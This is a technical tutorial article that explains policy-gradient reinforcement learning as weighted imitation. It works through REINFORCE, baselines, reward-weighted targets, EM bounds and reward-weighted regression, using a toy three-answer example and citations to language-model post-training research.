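# Reinforcement learning as weighted maximum likelihood: from REINFORCE to the unified objectives of language model post-training

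## What do imitation and policy gradient have in common?

Reinforcement learning as weighted maximum likelihood is the idea that a program can learn from rewards in almost the same way as it learns from examples, by making certain outputs more probable, some more strongly than others. Researchers developed the idea in the 1990s on small neural networks and simple control problems. It matters again because developers use both methods to train language models, which are programs that assign a probability to every text that might follow a given text. In imitation, the developer supplies responses and training raises their probability. Practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning for language models and behaviour cloning for programs that control robots or vehicles. In policy-gradient training, a branch of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each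 one a number, and training adjusts the model in the direction that raises the average score.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) puts fine-tuning, rejection sampling (training a model on only those of its own responses that pass a check) and policy gradient into one formula. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) goes further and argues that all such methods serve a common objective. If that is right, developers could merge training stages that they now run one after another, as *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) already does.

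### One prompt and three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt x. It gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. These probabilities make up its policy π, the distribution from which it draws its response y given the prompt. A scoring rule assigns a reward r of 1 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C, so the model is least likely to give the answer with the highest reward.

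The expected reward J is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy:

J = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

A model that always answered C would have an expected reward of 4. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, as in *Select and Improve* (2026), the expected reward is the probability that a response is correct, called the success probability.

Real responses are longer than one letter. A language model writes them one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the older terms of reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) covers the general problem, in which an agent acts many times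 in an environment and its rewards add up. One prompt with one scored response is about the simplest case of this problem, and it is enough for most of the argument.

The log-likelihood of a response is the natural logarithm of its probability, log π(y | x). For C it is log 0.1, or about −2.30, and a response with probability 1 has log-likelihood 0. Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, so training code works with them. Imitation maximizes the average log-likelihood of the responses in its data.

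The score function, ∇ log π(y | x), is the gradient of that log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. It points in the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log-probability of y fastest. This vector has billions of entries in a large model, but the toy model has only three parameters, one number per answer, called logits. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of log π(C) is then 1 − π(C) for the logit of C, −π(A) for the logit of A, and −π(B) for the logit of B. The same pattern holds for the other answers.

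| Answer | Probability | Reward | Log-likelihood | Score function (logits of A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.51 | (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1) |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | −1.20 | (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | −2.30 | (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) |

One more definition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q ‖ π) = sum over y of q(y) × log( q(y) / π(y) )

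The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. As Song and colleagues note, the imitation loss differs from KL(data ‖ policy) only by a constant that does not depend on the parameters, so imitation moves the policy towards the distribution of its data. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the answer in the data is always C and the policy gives C with probability 1/10, KL(data ‖ policy) is log 10, about 2.30, while KL(policy ‖ data) is infinite, because the policy sometimes gives answers that never appear in the data. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) points out that this order is one of the differences there can be between imitation and reward maximization.

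### One sum for both updates

Imitation takes N responses y₁, …, y_N from its data and moves the parameters a small distance along the average of their score functions. If the data hold just the answer C, the direction is the last row of the table:

(−0.6, −0.3, +0.9)

This expression is the target answer, coded as (0, 0, 1), minus the current probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the same expression for each token of a fine-tuned response, with the sign reversed because it describes a loss. In the simple classifier of *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), the expression is multiplied by the input.

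With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.585, 0.302, 0.113). B becomes slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because A's logit fell further. The update didn't use rewards, but the expected reward rises from 1.60 to about 1.64 because the answer in the data happened to be the best one. If the data had contained A instead, the same procedure would have lowered the expected reward.

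REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm that Williams published in 1992, draws its N responses from the policy itself and multiplies each score function by the reward of that response before averaging. This works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so that the average over the policy's own draws is the gradient of J. Both updates therefore have the form

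(1/N) × sum over i of wᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. Imitation sets every weight to 1. REINFORCE sets it to the reward.

If the model draws C, REINFORCE moves along 4 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), which is the imitation step on C at four times the length. But the model draws C only one time in ten. Six times in ten it draws A, and REINFORCE moves along (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1), which makes the worst answer more likely. A single policy-gradient step can easily go the wrong way, and the guarantee holds only for the average over draws.

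### What separates the methods

Training methods that share this sum differ only in who produced the samples, what weight each sample gets, and whether the trainer refreshes the samples and weights as the policy changes. The table lists some common combinations. On-policy distillation (fourth row) trains a student model to match a teacher model on responses the student wrote. DAgger (last row), an older technique from robotics, lets the student help choose which actions are taken, while the teacher supplies the correct action at every step.

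| Method | Who produced the responses | Weight | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People or a stronger model | 1 | No |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The model before this round of training | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | No |
| REINFORCE | The current policy | The reward | At every step |
| On-policy distillation | The current policy | The teacher's log-likelihood minus the student's | Every round |
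| DAgger | The teacher, in situations the student helped to bring about | 1 | Every round |

Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from any other source. According to Zhao and colleagues, outside samples can expose a model to behaviour it would hardly ever produce (answer C, for instance), while its own samples expose it to the situations it actually gets into. The difference grows when a task takes many steps, since one early mistake leads to situations that no demonstration covers.

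*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of the situation and the source of the response as separate choices. The paper uses DAgger to train a model of 4 billion parameters to repair software, keeping every weight in the likelihood at 1. The model solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. That was 3.9 percentage points more than the best rival method, and the lead over plain imitation was larger. This suggests that the source of the situations matters even when the likelihood weights do not change, but the test is not clean because plain imitation had 684 trajectories to learn from, while DAgger collected up to 512 in each of five rounds.

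How often the training samples are refreshed can change the result a good deal. Shao and colleagues trained one model on correct responses drawn from its starting version and another on correct responses drawn from the current policy. The two did about equally well early on, but the model trained on fresh samples later did clearly better on two benchmarks. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that refreshing less often can work better when the model starts out weak. They studied a version of REINFORCE that draws new samples only once every S steps, in a toy problem much like the one above but with exact averages in place of random draws. Suppose there are three answers and the best one starts with a small probability x. With fresh samples at every step, the policy stays stuck near worse answers for a time that grows at least as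 fast as 1/x². Refreshing only about every 1/x steps gets it close to the best answer in a time of order (1/x) × log(1/x).

### Equal form, unequal objectives

Almost any update can be written in the common form, so sharing it does not show that imitation and policy gradient are the same method with different settings. In the example, giving the score function of A weight +1 and that of C weight −1 produces the sum (+1, 0, −1), which promotes the worst answer at the expense of the best. Weighted sums of the three score functions can produce any change in the policy that changing the three logits can. The form therefore covers training for low reward as well as training for high reward, and what the training is for depends on where the weights and the samples come from.

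Imitation and policy gradient both add up weighted score functions at every step, but they can lead to different policies. Suppose a teacher answers A half the time and C half the time. The best imitation can do is copy the teacher exactly, which earns an expected reward of 2.5. The policy with the highest expected reward always answers C and earns 4.

Small changes in the weights can also change the objective. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a problem and two are correct. REINFORCE gives each correct response a weight of 1/10. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) divide by the number of correct responses instead, so each gets 1/2. They prove that REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the success probability, while their method does so for an approximation to its logarithm that improves as the model writes more responses. Maximizing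 the logarithm puts more emphasis on problems that the model seldom solves.

Authors of the recent unifications differ on how much they read into the shared formula. Li and colleagues write that they do not mean to claim that all the algorithms are identical. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* calls the weighted log-likelihood a surrogate for the gradient, which need not make the objectives equal. Lv and colleagues do claim a common objective, which they build by adding an imitation term to the expected reward. When does the shared form reflect a shared objective, and when is it only shared notation? Much of the answer was in print before anyone fine-tuned a large language model. The main works, in order:

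- 1989: Pomerleau describes ALVINN, a neural network that learns to steer a vehicle by imitation.
- 1992: Williams publishes REINFORCE.
- 1997: Dayan and Hinton apply expectation-maximization, a method for fitting models with hidden variables, to reinforcement learning.
- 2007: Peters and Schaal introduce reward-weighted regression, which makes each policy update a weighted fit.
- 2010: Peters and colleagues derive a similar update from a limit on how far the policy may move.
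- 2016: Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, train on outputs sampled in proportion to their exponentiated reward.
- 2018: Levine publishes a tutorial on control as probabilistic inference.
- 2019: Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, weight actions by how far they beat the average.
- 2020: Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, restate the older results for a wider audience.
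- 2024: *DeepSeekMath* brings the common formula to language models.
- March 2025: Le Roux and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, examine what happens when training drops the bad samples.
- July 2025: Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating selected data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward.
- September 2025: Lv and colleagues propose their common objective.
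- September 2025: *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects fine-tuning to reward-weighted regression.
- February 2026: Tajwar and colleagues separate the success probability from its logarithm.
- September 2026: Wang and colleagues analyse REINFORCE with stale samples.
- October 2026: Song and colleagues train from raw text to rewards with one likelihood loss.

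## Is a policy-gradient step a form of weighted imitation?

A policy-gradient step is an imitation step towards a version of the current policy in which high-reward responses are more common. This equivalence is exact for one step but no longer holds once the policy has moved. Both facts follow from the derivation of REINFORCE.

### From the expected reward to an update

The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

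J = sum over y of π(y | x) × r(y)

The rewards don't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = sum over y of r(y) × ∇π(y | x)

With three answers a computer can evaluate this directly. With a language model there are far too many possible responses, and sampling doesn't help yet, because the sum is not an average over the policy's draws. The log-derivative identity turns it into one. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u, so

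∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Putting this into the previous line gives

∇J = sum over y of π(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Every term is now weighted by the probability of its response, so REINFORCE estimates ∇J by averaging over responses sampled from the policy. The trainer needs rewards only for the sampled responses, and the scoring rule can be anything that returns a number.

In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 4, the three terms add up to (−0.36, +0.12, +0.24) for the logits of A, B and C. On average, REINFORCE therefore lowers A's logit and raises the other two, C's the most. For softmax logits, each entry can also be computed directly as the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward. For C, that is 0.1 × (4 − 1.6) = 0.24.

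### Why a baseline leaves the average alone

When all rewards are positive, every draw makes the drawn answer more likely, even if it is the worst one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This adds −b × ∇ log π(y | x) to each sample's update, and the average of that extra term is zero:

sum over y of π(y | x) × b × ∇ log π(y | x) = b × sum over y of ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

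The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The proof requires factoring the baseline b out of the sum, so b must not depend on the answer drawn. If b equaled the drawn answer's own reward, every update would be zero.

| Answer drawn | Probability | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (+0.40, −0.30, −0.10) | (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06) |
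| B | 0.3 | (−1.20, +1.40, −0.20) | (−0.24, +0.28, −0.04) |
| C | 0.1 | (−2.40, −1.20, +3.60) | (−1.44, −0.72, +2.16) |
| Average | | (−0.36, +0.12, +0.24) | (−0.36, +0.12, +0.24) |

With the average reward as the baseline, drawing A now makes A less likely, and the variance of the update, summed over the three logits, falls from 3.00 to 0.62. The variance is lowest when the baseline is instead an average that weights each reward by the squared length of its score function. That baseline is 2.18 here and gives a variance of 0.44. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, expect the best baseline for language models to be above the average reward too, because longer responses have longer score vectors and tend to earn higher rewards.

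### What Williams proved

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, stated the rule for networks whose units give random outputs. After each trial, every parameter w changes by

Δw = α × (r − b) × e

Here α is the learning rate, b is the baseline, and e, the "characteristic eligibility", is the score function's entry for w. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". For a logistic unit that outputs y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise, the eligibility of the parameter on input x is (y − p) × x. Imitation would take the same step if the unit's own random output were the correct answer, so the resemblance was visible from the start.

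Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. If all parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient. A second theorem covers episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, where the update multiplies the reward by the sum of the steps' eligibilities. This includes a language model that writes a response token by token and then receives one score. Williams found this version especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that happened in the episode.

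Neither theorem shows that training converges. Williams said so and gave the example of an older two-action learning rule that counts as a REINFORCE algorithm. The rule always settles on one action, and with some probability it settles on the worse one, even though its average movement is always towards the better one. Each time the rule picks the worse action and receives the same positive reward, it multiplies the probability of the better action by a constant factor below 1, so after an unlucky run it may never pick the better action again.

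For one-step problems with softmax policies, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that policy gradient converges to the best action with a constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant learning rate, with probability 1. An action's probability shrinks more slowly here than under the older rule. With two answers and softmax logits, t wrong draws in a row shrink the better answer's probability only in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the better answer is certain to come up again.

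These theorems concern a single repeated choice from a fixed list. They don't cover a network that shares its parameters across prompts, and they give no guarantee about how long convergence takes.

The choice of baseline can determine whether some relatives of REINFORCE converge. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, divides the softmax update by the probability of the drawn action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran it on two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. They also built a three-action problem in which the policy can get stuck with the lowest-variance baseline but always reaches the best action with a higher-variance one. A low baseline makes the update raise the probability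 of whichever action was just drawn, while a high baseline makes the update lower it, so the policy tries other actions.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best action if the baseline is the average reward and the learning rate is suitably controlled. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by lowering their variance, which is unbounded with or without it. The usual textbook account, in which a baseline only reduces variance, is therefore incomplete.

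### The reward-weighted target

The exact link to imitation is Proposition 1 of Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*. Let π_t be the policy at the moment of the update. Multiply each response's probability by its reward and divide by the expected reward, so that the results sum to 1:

q(y) = π_t(y | x) × r(y) / J(π_t)

This is the reward-weighted target. In the example it is (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) / 1.6, or (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). Now treat q as a fixed data distribution and train a policy π to imitate it, which means lowering KL(q ‖ π). The imitation step points along

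sum over y of q(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) = (1 / J(π_t)) × sum over y of π_t(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

At π = π_t, the sum on the right is the policy gradient. So REINFORCE takes, on average, one step of imitation on data from q, with the step length multiplied by J(π_t). In the example, imitation moves the logits in the direction of target minus policy, (−0.225, +0.075, +0.15), and multiplying this by J(π_t) = 1.6 gives the policy gradient, (−0.36, +0.12, +0.24).

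When rewards are 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the target is the policy's own distribution over its correct responses. The REINFORCE step is then a step of rejection sampling fine-tuning on fresh samples, scaled by the success probability.

The proposition assumes positive returns. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged, by the baseline argument, but moves the target to about (0.57, 0.31, 0.12), close to the current policy. The multiplier J also grows, which exactly offsets the nearer target in a single step. Subtracting 1.6 from every reward instead gives A a negative weight, so the weights no longer form a probability distribution. A policy-gradient step therefore has no single natural target. Each way of shifting the rewards to be positive gives a different target but the same first step.

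### Why the match lasts for one step

The current policy appears twice in the policy gradient, first in determining how often each response is sampled and again inside the logarithm. Imitating q freezes the first copy and updates only the second. The policy gradient and the imitation gradient therefore coincide only until the first update, which makes the two copies differ.

Suppose training continues on the frozen target until the policy matches it, at (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The expected reward has risen from 1.6 to 2.125, and the imitation gradient is now zero. The policy gradient at the same point is about (−0.42, −0.05, +0.47), so there is plenty left to gain. Its entry for B has also changed sign. B's reward of 2 was above average at the start and is now below average, but frozen samples still carry the old comparison. (Whether a full fit to the target always improves the policy is a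 separate question, which the next section takes up.)

This is why refreshing the samples matters. Wang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with stale samples still reaches the best answer if the trainer keeps refreshing them at a fixed interval, however long. The proof assumes softmax policies, exact averages and a small enough learning rate. The remaining gap in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the total number of steps, and the refresh interval affects only how long the early phase lasts.

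Fresh samples can be hard to get. In online advertising, the setting of Le Roux's *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016), a company may show several billion ads a day but can release a new bidding policy only every few hours or days. Le Roux pointed out that the equality with the policy gradient holds only for the first update, and proposed updating the weights while keeping the same samples. After each fit, the trainer multiplies each old sample's reward by the ratio of its probability under the newly fitted policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, then fits again. On a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, several such refits per batch improved performance, until the ratios made the estimates too noisy.

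### Improvement and projection

Ghosh and colleagues use the proposition to describe policy gradient as alternating between two operations, improvement and projection. Improvement replaces the policy with its reward-weighted target. Projection finds the policy in the model's family that is closest to that target, since a network with limited parameters may not represent it exactly. REINFORCE takes one gradient step of the projection and then computes a new target, so completing the projection each time gives a different algorithm.

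Both algorithms leave the best policy in the family unchanged (Proposition 2). At that policy ∇J is zero, and so is the imitation gradient towards its reward-weighted target, which equals ∇J divided by J. Strictly, this shows only that the fit has zero slope there, but that is enough when the fit has a single optimum, as it does for softmax logits. The argument also applies to any other policy where ∇J is zero, including bad ones. For example, a policy that always answers A is its own target, so training never changes it.

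Targets that weight high rewards more heavily don't share this property. Squaring the rewards in the example gives a target with an expected reward of 2.76 instead of 2.125. But when the model can't represent such a target, the closest policy it can represent may be worse than the one it started from. Ghosh and colleagues tested higher powers of the reward in a small grid of four rooms, with a policy that used the same parameters in every location. The policy improved faster at first but settled on an inferior route. Lowering the power to 1 over the course of training fixed this, as did changing the measure of closeness used in the projection.

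### Is the current policy the best source of samples?

The projection doesn't require samples from the current policy. Reweighting by reward improves any policy whose samples don't all earn the same reward, so a trainer could start from a better policy μ and imitate its reward-weighted version. Ghosh and colleagues consider the extreme case, where μ is the best policy in the family. The reward-weighted update on μ's samples then leads to the best policy from any starting point, without correcting for the difference between μ and the current policy. In the example, μ always answers C, and the first step moves along (−2.4, −1.2, +3.6), ten times as far as the policy gradient's average step. Later steps shrink as the policy approaches C. Every sample has the same weight, 4, so this is ordinary imitation of an expert.

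The limiting case has no practical use because it requires the best policy in advance. But it shows that the current policy isn't always the best source of samples, and that an uncorrected off-policy update isn't always a mistake. Whether such an update helps depends on the quality of μ. If μ always answered A, the model would learn to answer A.

Chung and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. When a policy learns only from its own samples, a bad update leads to worse samples, which lead to further bad updates. They prove that sampling every action with a large enough probability at each step is sufficient for convergence.

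### Baselines in language model training

The proof that baselines don't bias the gradient assumes samples from the current policy, and language model training rarely meets that condition exactly. Developers usually generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The copy of the model that generates responses may also be some updates behind the one being trained.

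Suppose the policy has moved to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) while the samples still come from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and suppose every answer earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, but the average update is the sampler's probabilities minus the policy's, or (+0.1, 0, −0.1). It pulls the policy back towards the sampler. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this pull drift. With the original rewards of 1, 2 and 4, the average update splits into two parts:

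(−0.20, +0.12, +0.08) = (−0.36, +0.12, +0.24) + (+0.16, 0, −0.16)

The first vector on the right is the covariance between reward and score function, which contains the information about which answers are better. The second is drift, which grows with the average reward. Le Roux found the same term in 2016, showing that adding a constant to all rewards adds a penalty on KL(sampler ‖ policy). The choice of baseline therefore changes the average update when training is off-policy, because it sets how strongly the model imitates its sampler.

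Whether drift does harm depends on whether the sampler is fixed. Marek and Ryabinin compared three reward schemes by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With a fixed sampler, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training. With a slightly perturbed sampler that they kept refreshing from the model, the same rewards gave the least stable training of the three. They explain that a fixed sampler is an ordinary teacher, which the model can match, while a refreshed sampler changes with the model and adds its error again at every step. Negative weights cause the opposite problem on fixed data, which a later section covers.

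Importance sampling, which multiplies each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the sampler, removes drift exactly. For a long response that ratio is a product of thousands of token ratios and can become enormous, so developers cap it or work token by token. Han and Hu show that capping brings the dependence on the baseline back. They also work out when the most common baseline, the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, is enough:

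- On-policy, it is harmless. The group average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition in the proof, but with G responses the only effect is to multiply the average gradient by (G − 1)/G.
- With one capped ratio for the whole response, it removes the dependence on constant shifts in the reward, and nothing more is needed.
- With capped ratios for single tokens, a bias generally remains, because the average score differs from one partial response to the next.

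Score centering deals with the last case. Marek and Ryabinin subtract from each token's score function the average score under the sampler, computed from the sampler's next-token probabilities. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model by storing the sampler's numbers at lower and lower precision. At mild settings, even the uncorrected policy gradient trained well, reaching 58% accuracy. At the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, capped importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. They deliberately exaggerated the mismatch to get results from short runs, so these gaps are weak evidence of how much the methods would differ in a carefully built system.

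Even with centering, an update computed from old samples differs from the true gradient at the new policy. In the example, the centered update is (−0.36, +0.12, +0.24), while the true gradient is (−0.45, +0.03, +0.42). Centering also removes the force that kept the policy near its samples. For softmax logits and a frozen sampler, the centered update stays the same however far the policy moves, so training never converges the way imitation of a fixed target does. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, found that centering can fail when the policy moves far from its sampler, particularly in tasks where one action changes what the model sees next. They added a penalty on KL(policy ‖ sampler) and combined it with capped ratios. This combination scored highest on all six of their multi-step tasks and improved on plain centering by 14.3% on AppWorld, a test of tool use.

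## When does fitting reward-weighted samples guarantee a better policy?

REINFORCE takes one small step towards the reward-weighted target and then computes a new target. A trainer could instead fit the target completely before drawing new samples. A complete fit never lowers the expected reward, provided that no reward is negative and the fit uses exact averages over the current policy. The gradient alone does not establish this guarantee, because it is only informative about small changes to the policy, and a complete fit makes much larger ones.

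### Hinton's switches

Hinton proposed a jump of this kind in 1989, for networks whose connections are random switches. Switch i is closed with probability pᵢ, independently of the other switches, and every trial ends with a non-negative reward. After many trials, Hinton's relative payoff procedure sets each probability to the share of the total reward that arrived while the switch was closed:

new pᵢ = (reward from trials with switch i closed) / (reward from all trials)

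If trials with the switch closed earned 70 of the 100 units of reward, the new probability of closing it is 0.7, whatever the old probability was. The procedure has no learning rate. Hinton reported that it always worked in practice, but he knew of no proof.

The procedure is a case of weighted imitation. Fitting independent switches to weighted trials by maximum likelihood sets each switch's probability of being closed to the weighted share of trials in which it was closed. With rewards as weights, this is Hinton's formula. Dayan and Hinton (1997) supplied the missing proof in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM).

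### The proof, line by line

Let π_t be the current policy, π any new policy and q the reward-weighted target, q(y) = π_t(y | x) × r(y) / J(π_t). Start with the logarithm of the new policy's expected reward:

log J(π) = log [ sum over y of π(y | x) × r(y) ]

Multiply and divide each term by q(y), which changes nothing:

log J(π) = log [ sum over y of q(y) × π(y | x) × r(y) / q(y) ]

The bracket is now an average over q. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

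log J(π) ≥ sum over y of q(y) × log [ π(y | x) × r(y) / q(y) ]

Finally, put in the definition of q. The reward cancels inside the logarithm and leaves J(π_t) × π(y | x) / π_t(y | x), so

log J(π) ≥ log J(π_t) + sum over y of q(y) × [ log π(y | x) − log π_t(y | x) ]

The last sum is the improvement in average log-likelihood on the target, which equals KL(q ‖ π_t) − KL(q ‖ π). Any policy that imitates the target better than the current policy does therefore has a higher expected reward. The fit doesn't have to be complete, and the model doesn't have to be able to represent the target exactly. (Responses with zero reward drop out of the sums.)

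The mapping to EM treats rewards as probabilities. In the running example, we can divide the rewards 1, 2 and 4 by 4 and read the results as the chance that each answer leads to a "success", which gives 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. With the starting policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the overall chance of success is 0.4. If we observe a success but not the answer that led to it, the answer is a hidden variable.

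- **E-step:** Work out how probable each answer is, given the success. The result is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), the reward-weighted target.
- **M-step:** Fit the policy to those probabilities by maximum likelihood.

EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed event. Here that event is success, and its likelihood is the expected reward divided by 4.

The proof guarantees a better policy, but not the best one. Suppose two switches give a reward of 2 if both are open, 1 if both are closed and 0 if they differ. If each is independently closed with probability 0.8, the expected reward is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.72. Trials with both switches closed contribute 0.64 of this 0.72, so fitting the reward-weighted samples raises each switch's probability of being closed to 0.64/0.72 ≈ 0.89, and the expected reward rises to 0.81. Further rounds take both probabilities to 1 and the expected reward to 1,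 half the reward for two open switches. A policy with a separate probability for every combination of switches would instead converge to both open, because each round would double the odds of "both open" against "both closed".

### How much one round gains

In the example, the policy can match its target exactly, so each round multiplies every answer's probability by its reward and renormalizes. The last column gives the same policy's expected reward, on the original scale, when the trainer first adds 10 to every reward.

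| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward | Expected reward, training with 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 2.125 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 2.76 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.255 | 0.681 | 3.30 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.954 | 3.91 | 2.16 |

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which answer is best or by how much. But the first round now gains only about 0.07 instead of 0.525, and six rounds are needed to do the work of one. Proposition 5 of Ghosh and colleagues explains the slowdown. The expected reward of the target is the sum of π_t(y | x) × r(y)² / J, which is the average squared reward divided by the average reward. The average square is the variance plus the squared average, so

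J(new) = J × (1 + Var(R) / J²) = J + Var(R) / J

In the example, the variance is 0.84, so one round raises the expected reward by 0.84 / 1.6 = 0.525. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the variance unchanged but raises J to 11.6, which reduces the gain to 0.84 / 11.6 = 0.07. Subtracting 1 instead makes the rewards 0, 1 and 3, and a single round then takes the expected reward to 3.0 on the original scale. However, A now has probability zero and can never return. This does no harm if A really is the worst answer, but a trainer who estimates rewards from a few noisy trials may not know whether it is.

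Adding the same constant to every reward can change the policy that a complete fit produces, although it leaves REINFORCE's average step unchanged. A complete fit has no learning rate, but the choice of zero on the reward scale similarly affects how far the policy moves.

The formula also explains why training can stall. A policy of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an expected reward of 1.04, far below the maximum of 4, yet the next round raises it by less than 0.1 because the sampled rewards hardly vary. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a reason to use entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for keeping its choices varied.

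When rewards are 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the variance is J × (1 − J), and the formula gives a new expected reward of exactly 1. One complete and exact round would therefore make every response correct, however rarely the model succeeded before.

Proposition 5 describes the target itself, and a model that can only approximate the target may gain less. Proposition 6 covers that case. It holds for tasks of many steps, provided the new policy only takes actions that the current one sometimes takes:

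J(π) ≥ J(π_t) + sum over s of d(s) × sum over a of π_t(a | s) × Q(s, a) × log [ π(a | s) / π_t(a | s) ]

Here d(s) measures how often the current policy visits state s, counting later visits for less, and Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. For a single step it reduces to

J(π) ≥ J(π_t) × [ 1 + KL(q ‖ π_t) − KL(q ‖ π) ]

The proof uses the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z, which holds for every positive number z, in place of Jensen's inequality, and applies it to the ratio π / π_t. In the first round of the example, this bound guarantees an expected reward of at least 1.82, and the EM bound guarantees at least 1.83. The actual value is 2.125. Both bounds hold for policy changes of any size. The linear approximation behind the policy-gradient method PPO is not a lower bound on the expected reward. It matches the expected reward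 to first order and guarantees improvement only for small steps.

### Reward-weighted regression on robot arms

Peters and Schaal (2007) brought the EM argument to robotics in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. Engineers usually describe a robot arm's task by the path its hand should follow, but the motors act on the joints. An arm with spare joints can produce the same hand movement in infinitely many ways, and a good controller picks one that takes little effort. The standard formulas for doing this need accurate values for the arm's inertia and the forces on it, and small errors can make the arm unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted the arm to learn the motor commands without a model of these quantities.

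They treated each moment as a separate one-step problem. The state contains the joint positions, the joint velocities and the desired acceleration of the hand. The action is a set of motor commands, and the reward falls as the commands depart from those that would hold the arm in its resting posture. The policy draws commands from a bell curve around a linear function of the state. For a bell curve of fixed width, maximizing the log-likelihood means minimizing squared distance, so the M-step becomes weighted least squares, with an exact solution:

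θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

Φ holds the features of the states, Y the commands the robot tried, and W the weights, which are the transformed rewards divided by their sum. If the state is ignored, the new average command is a weighted average of the commands tried, so it never lies outside their range. For example, commands of 10, 12 and 15 with weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 give 13. A wild jump can break hardware, and Peters and Schaal gave the lack of dangerous jumps as one of the method's attractions.

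Averaging can fail because two sets of commands may each produce the correct hand movement while their average does not. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the range of joint positions and velocities into small regions and learned a separate linear controller in each. Within a small region, the average of valid commands is also valid.

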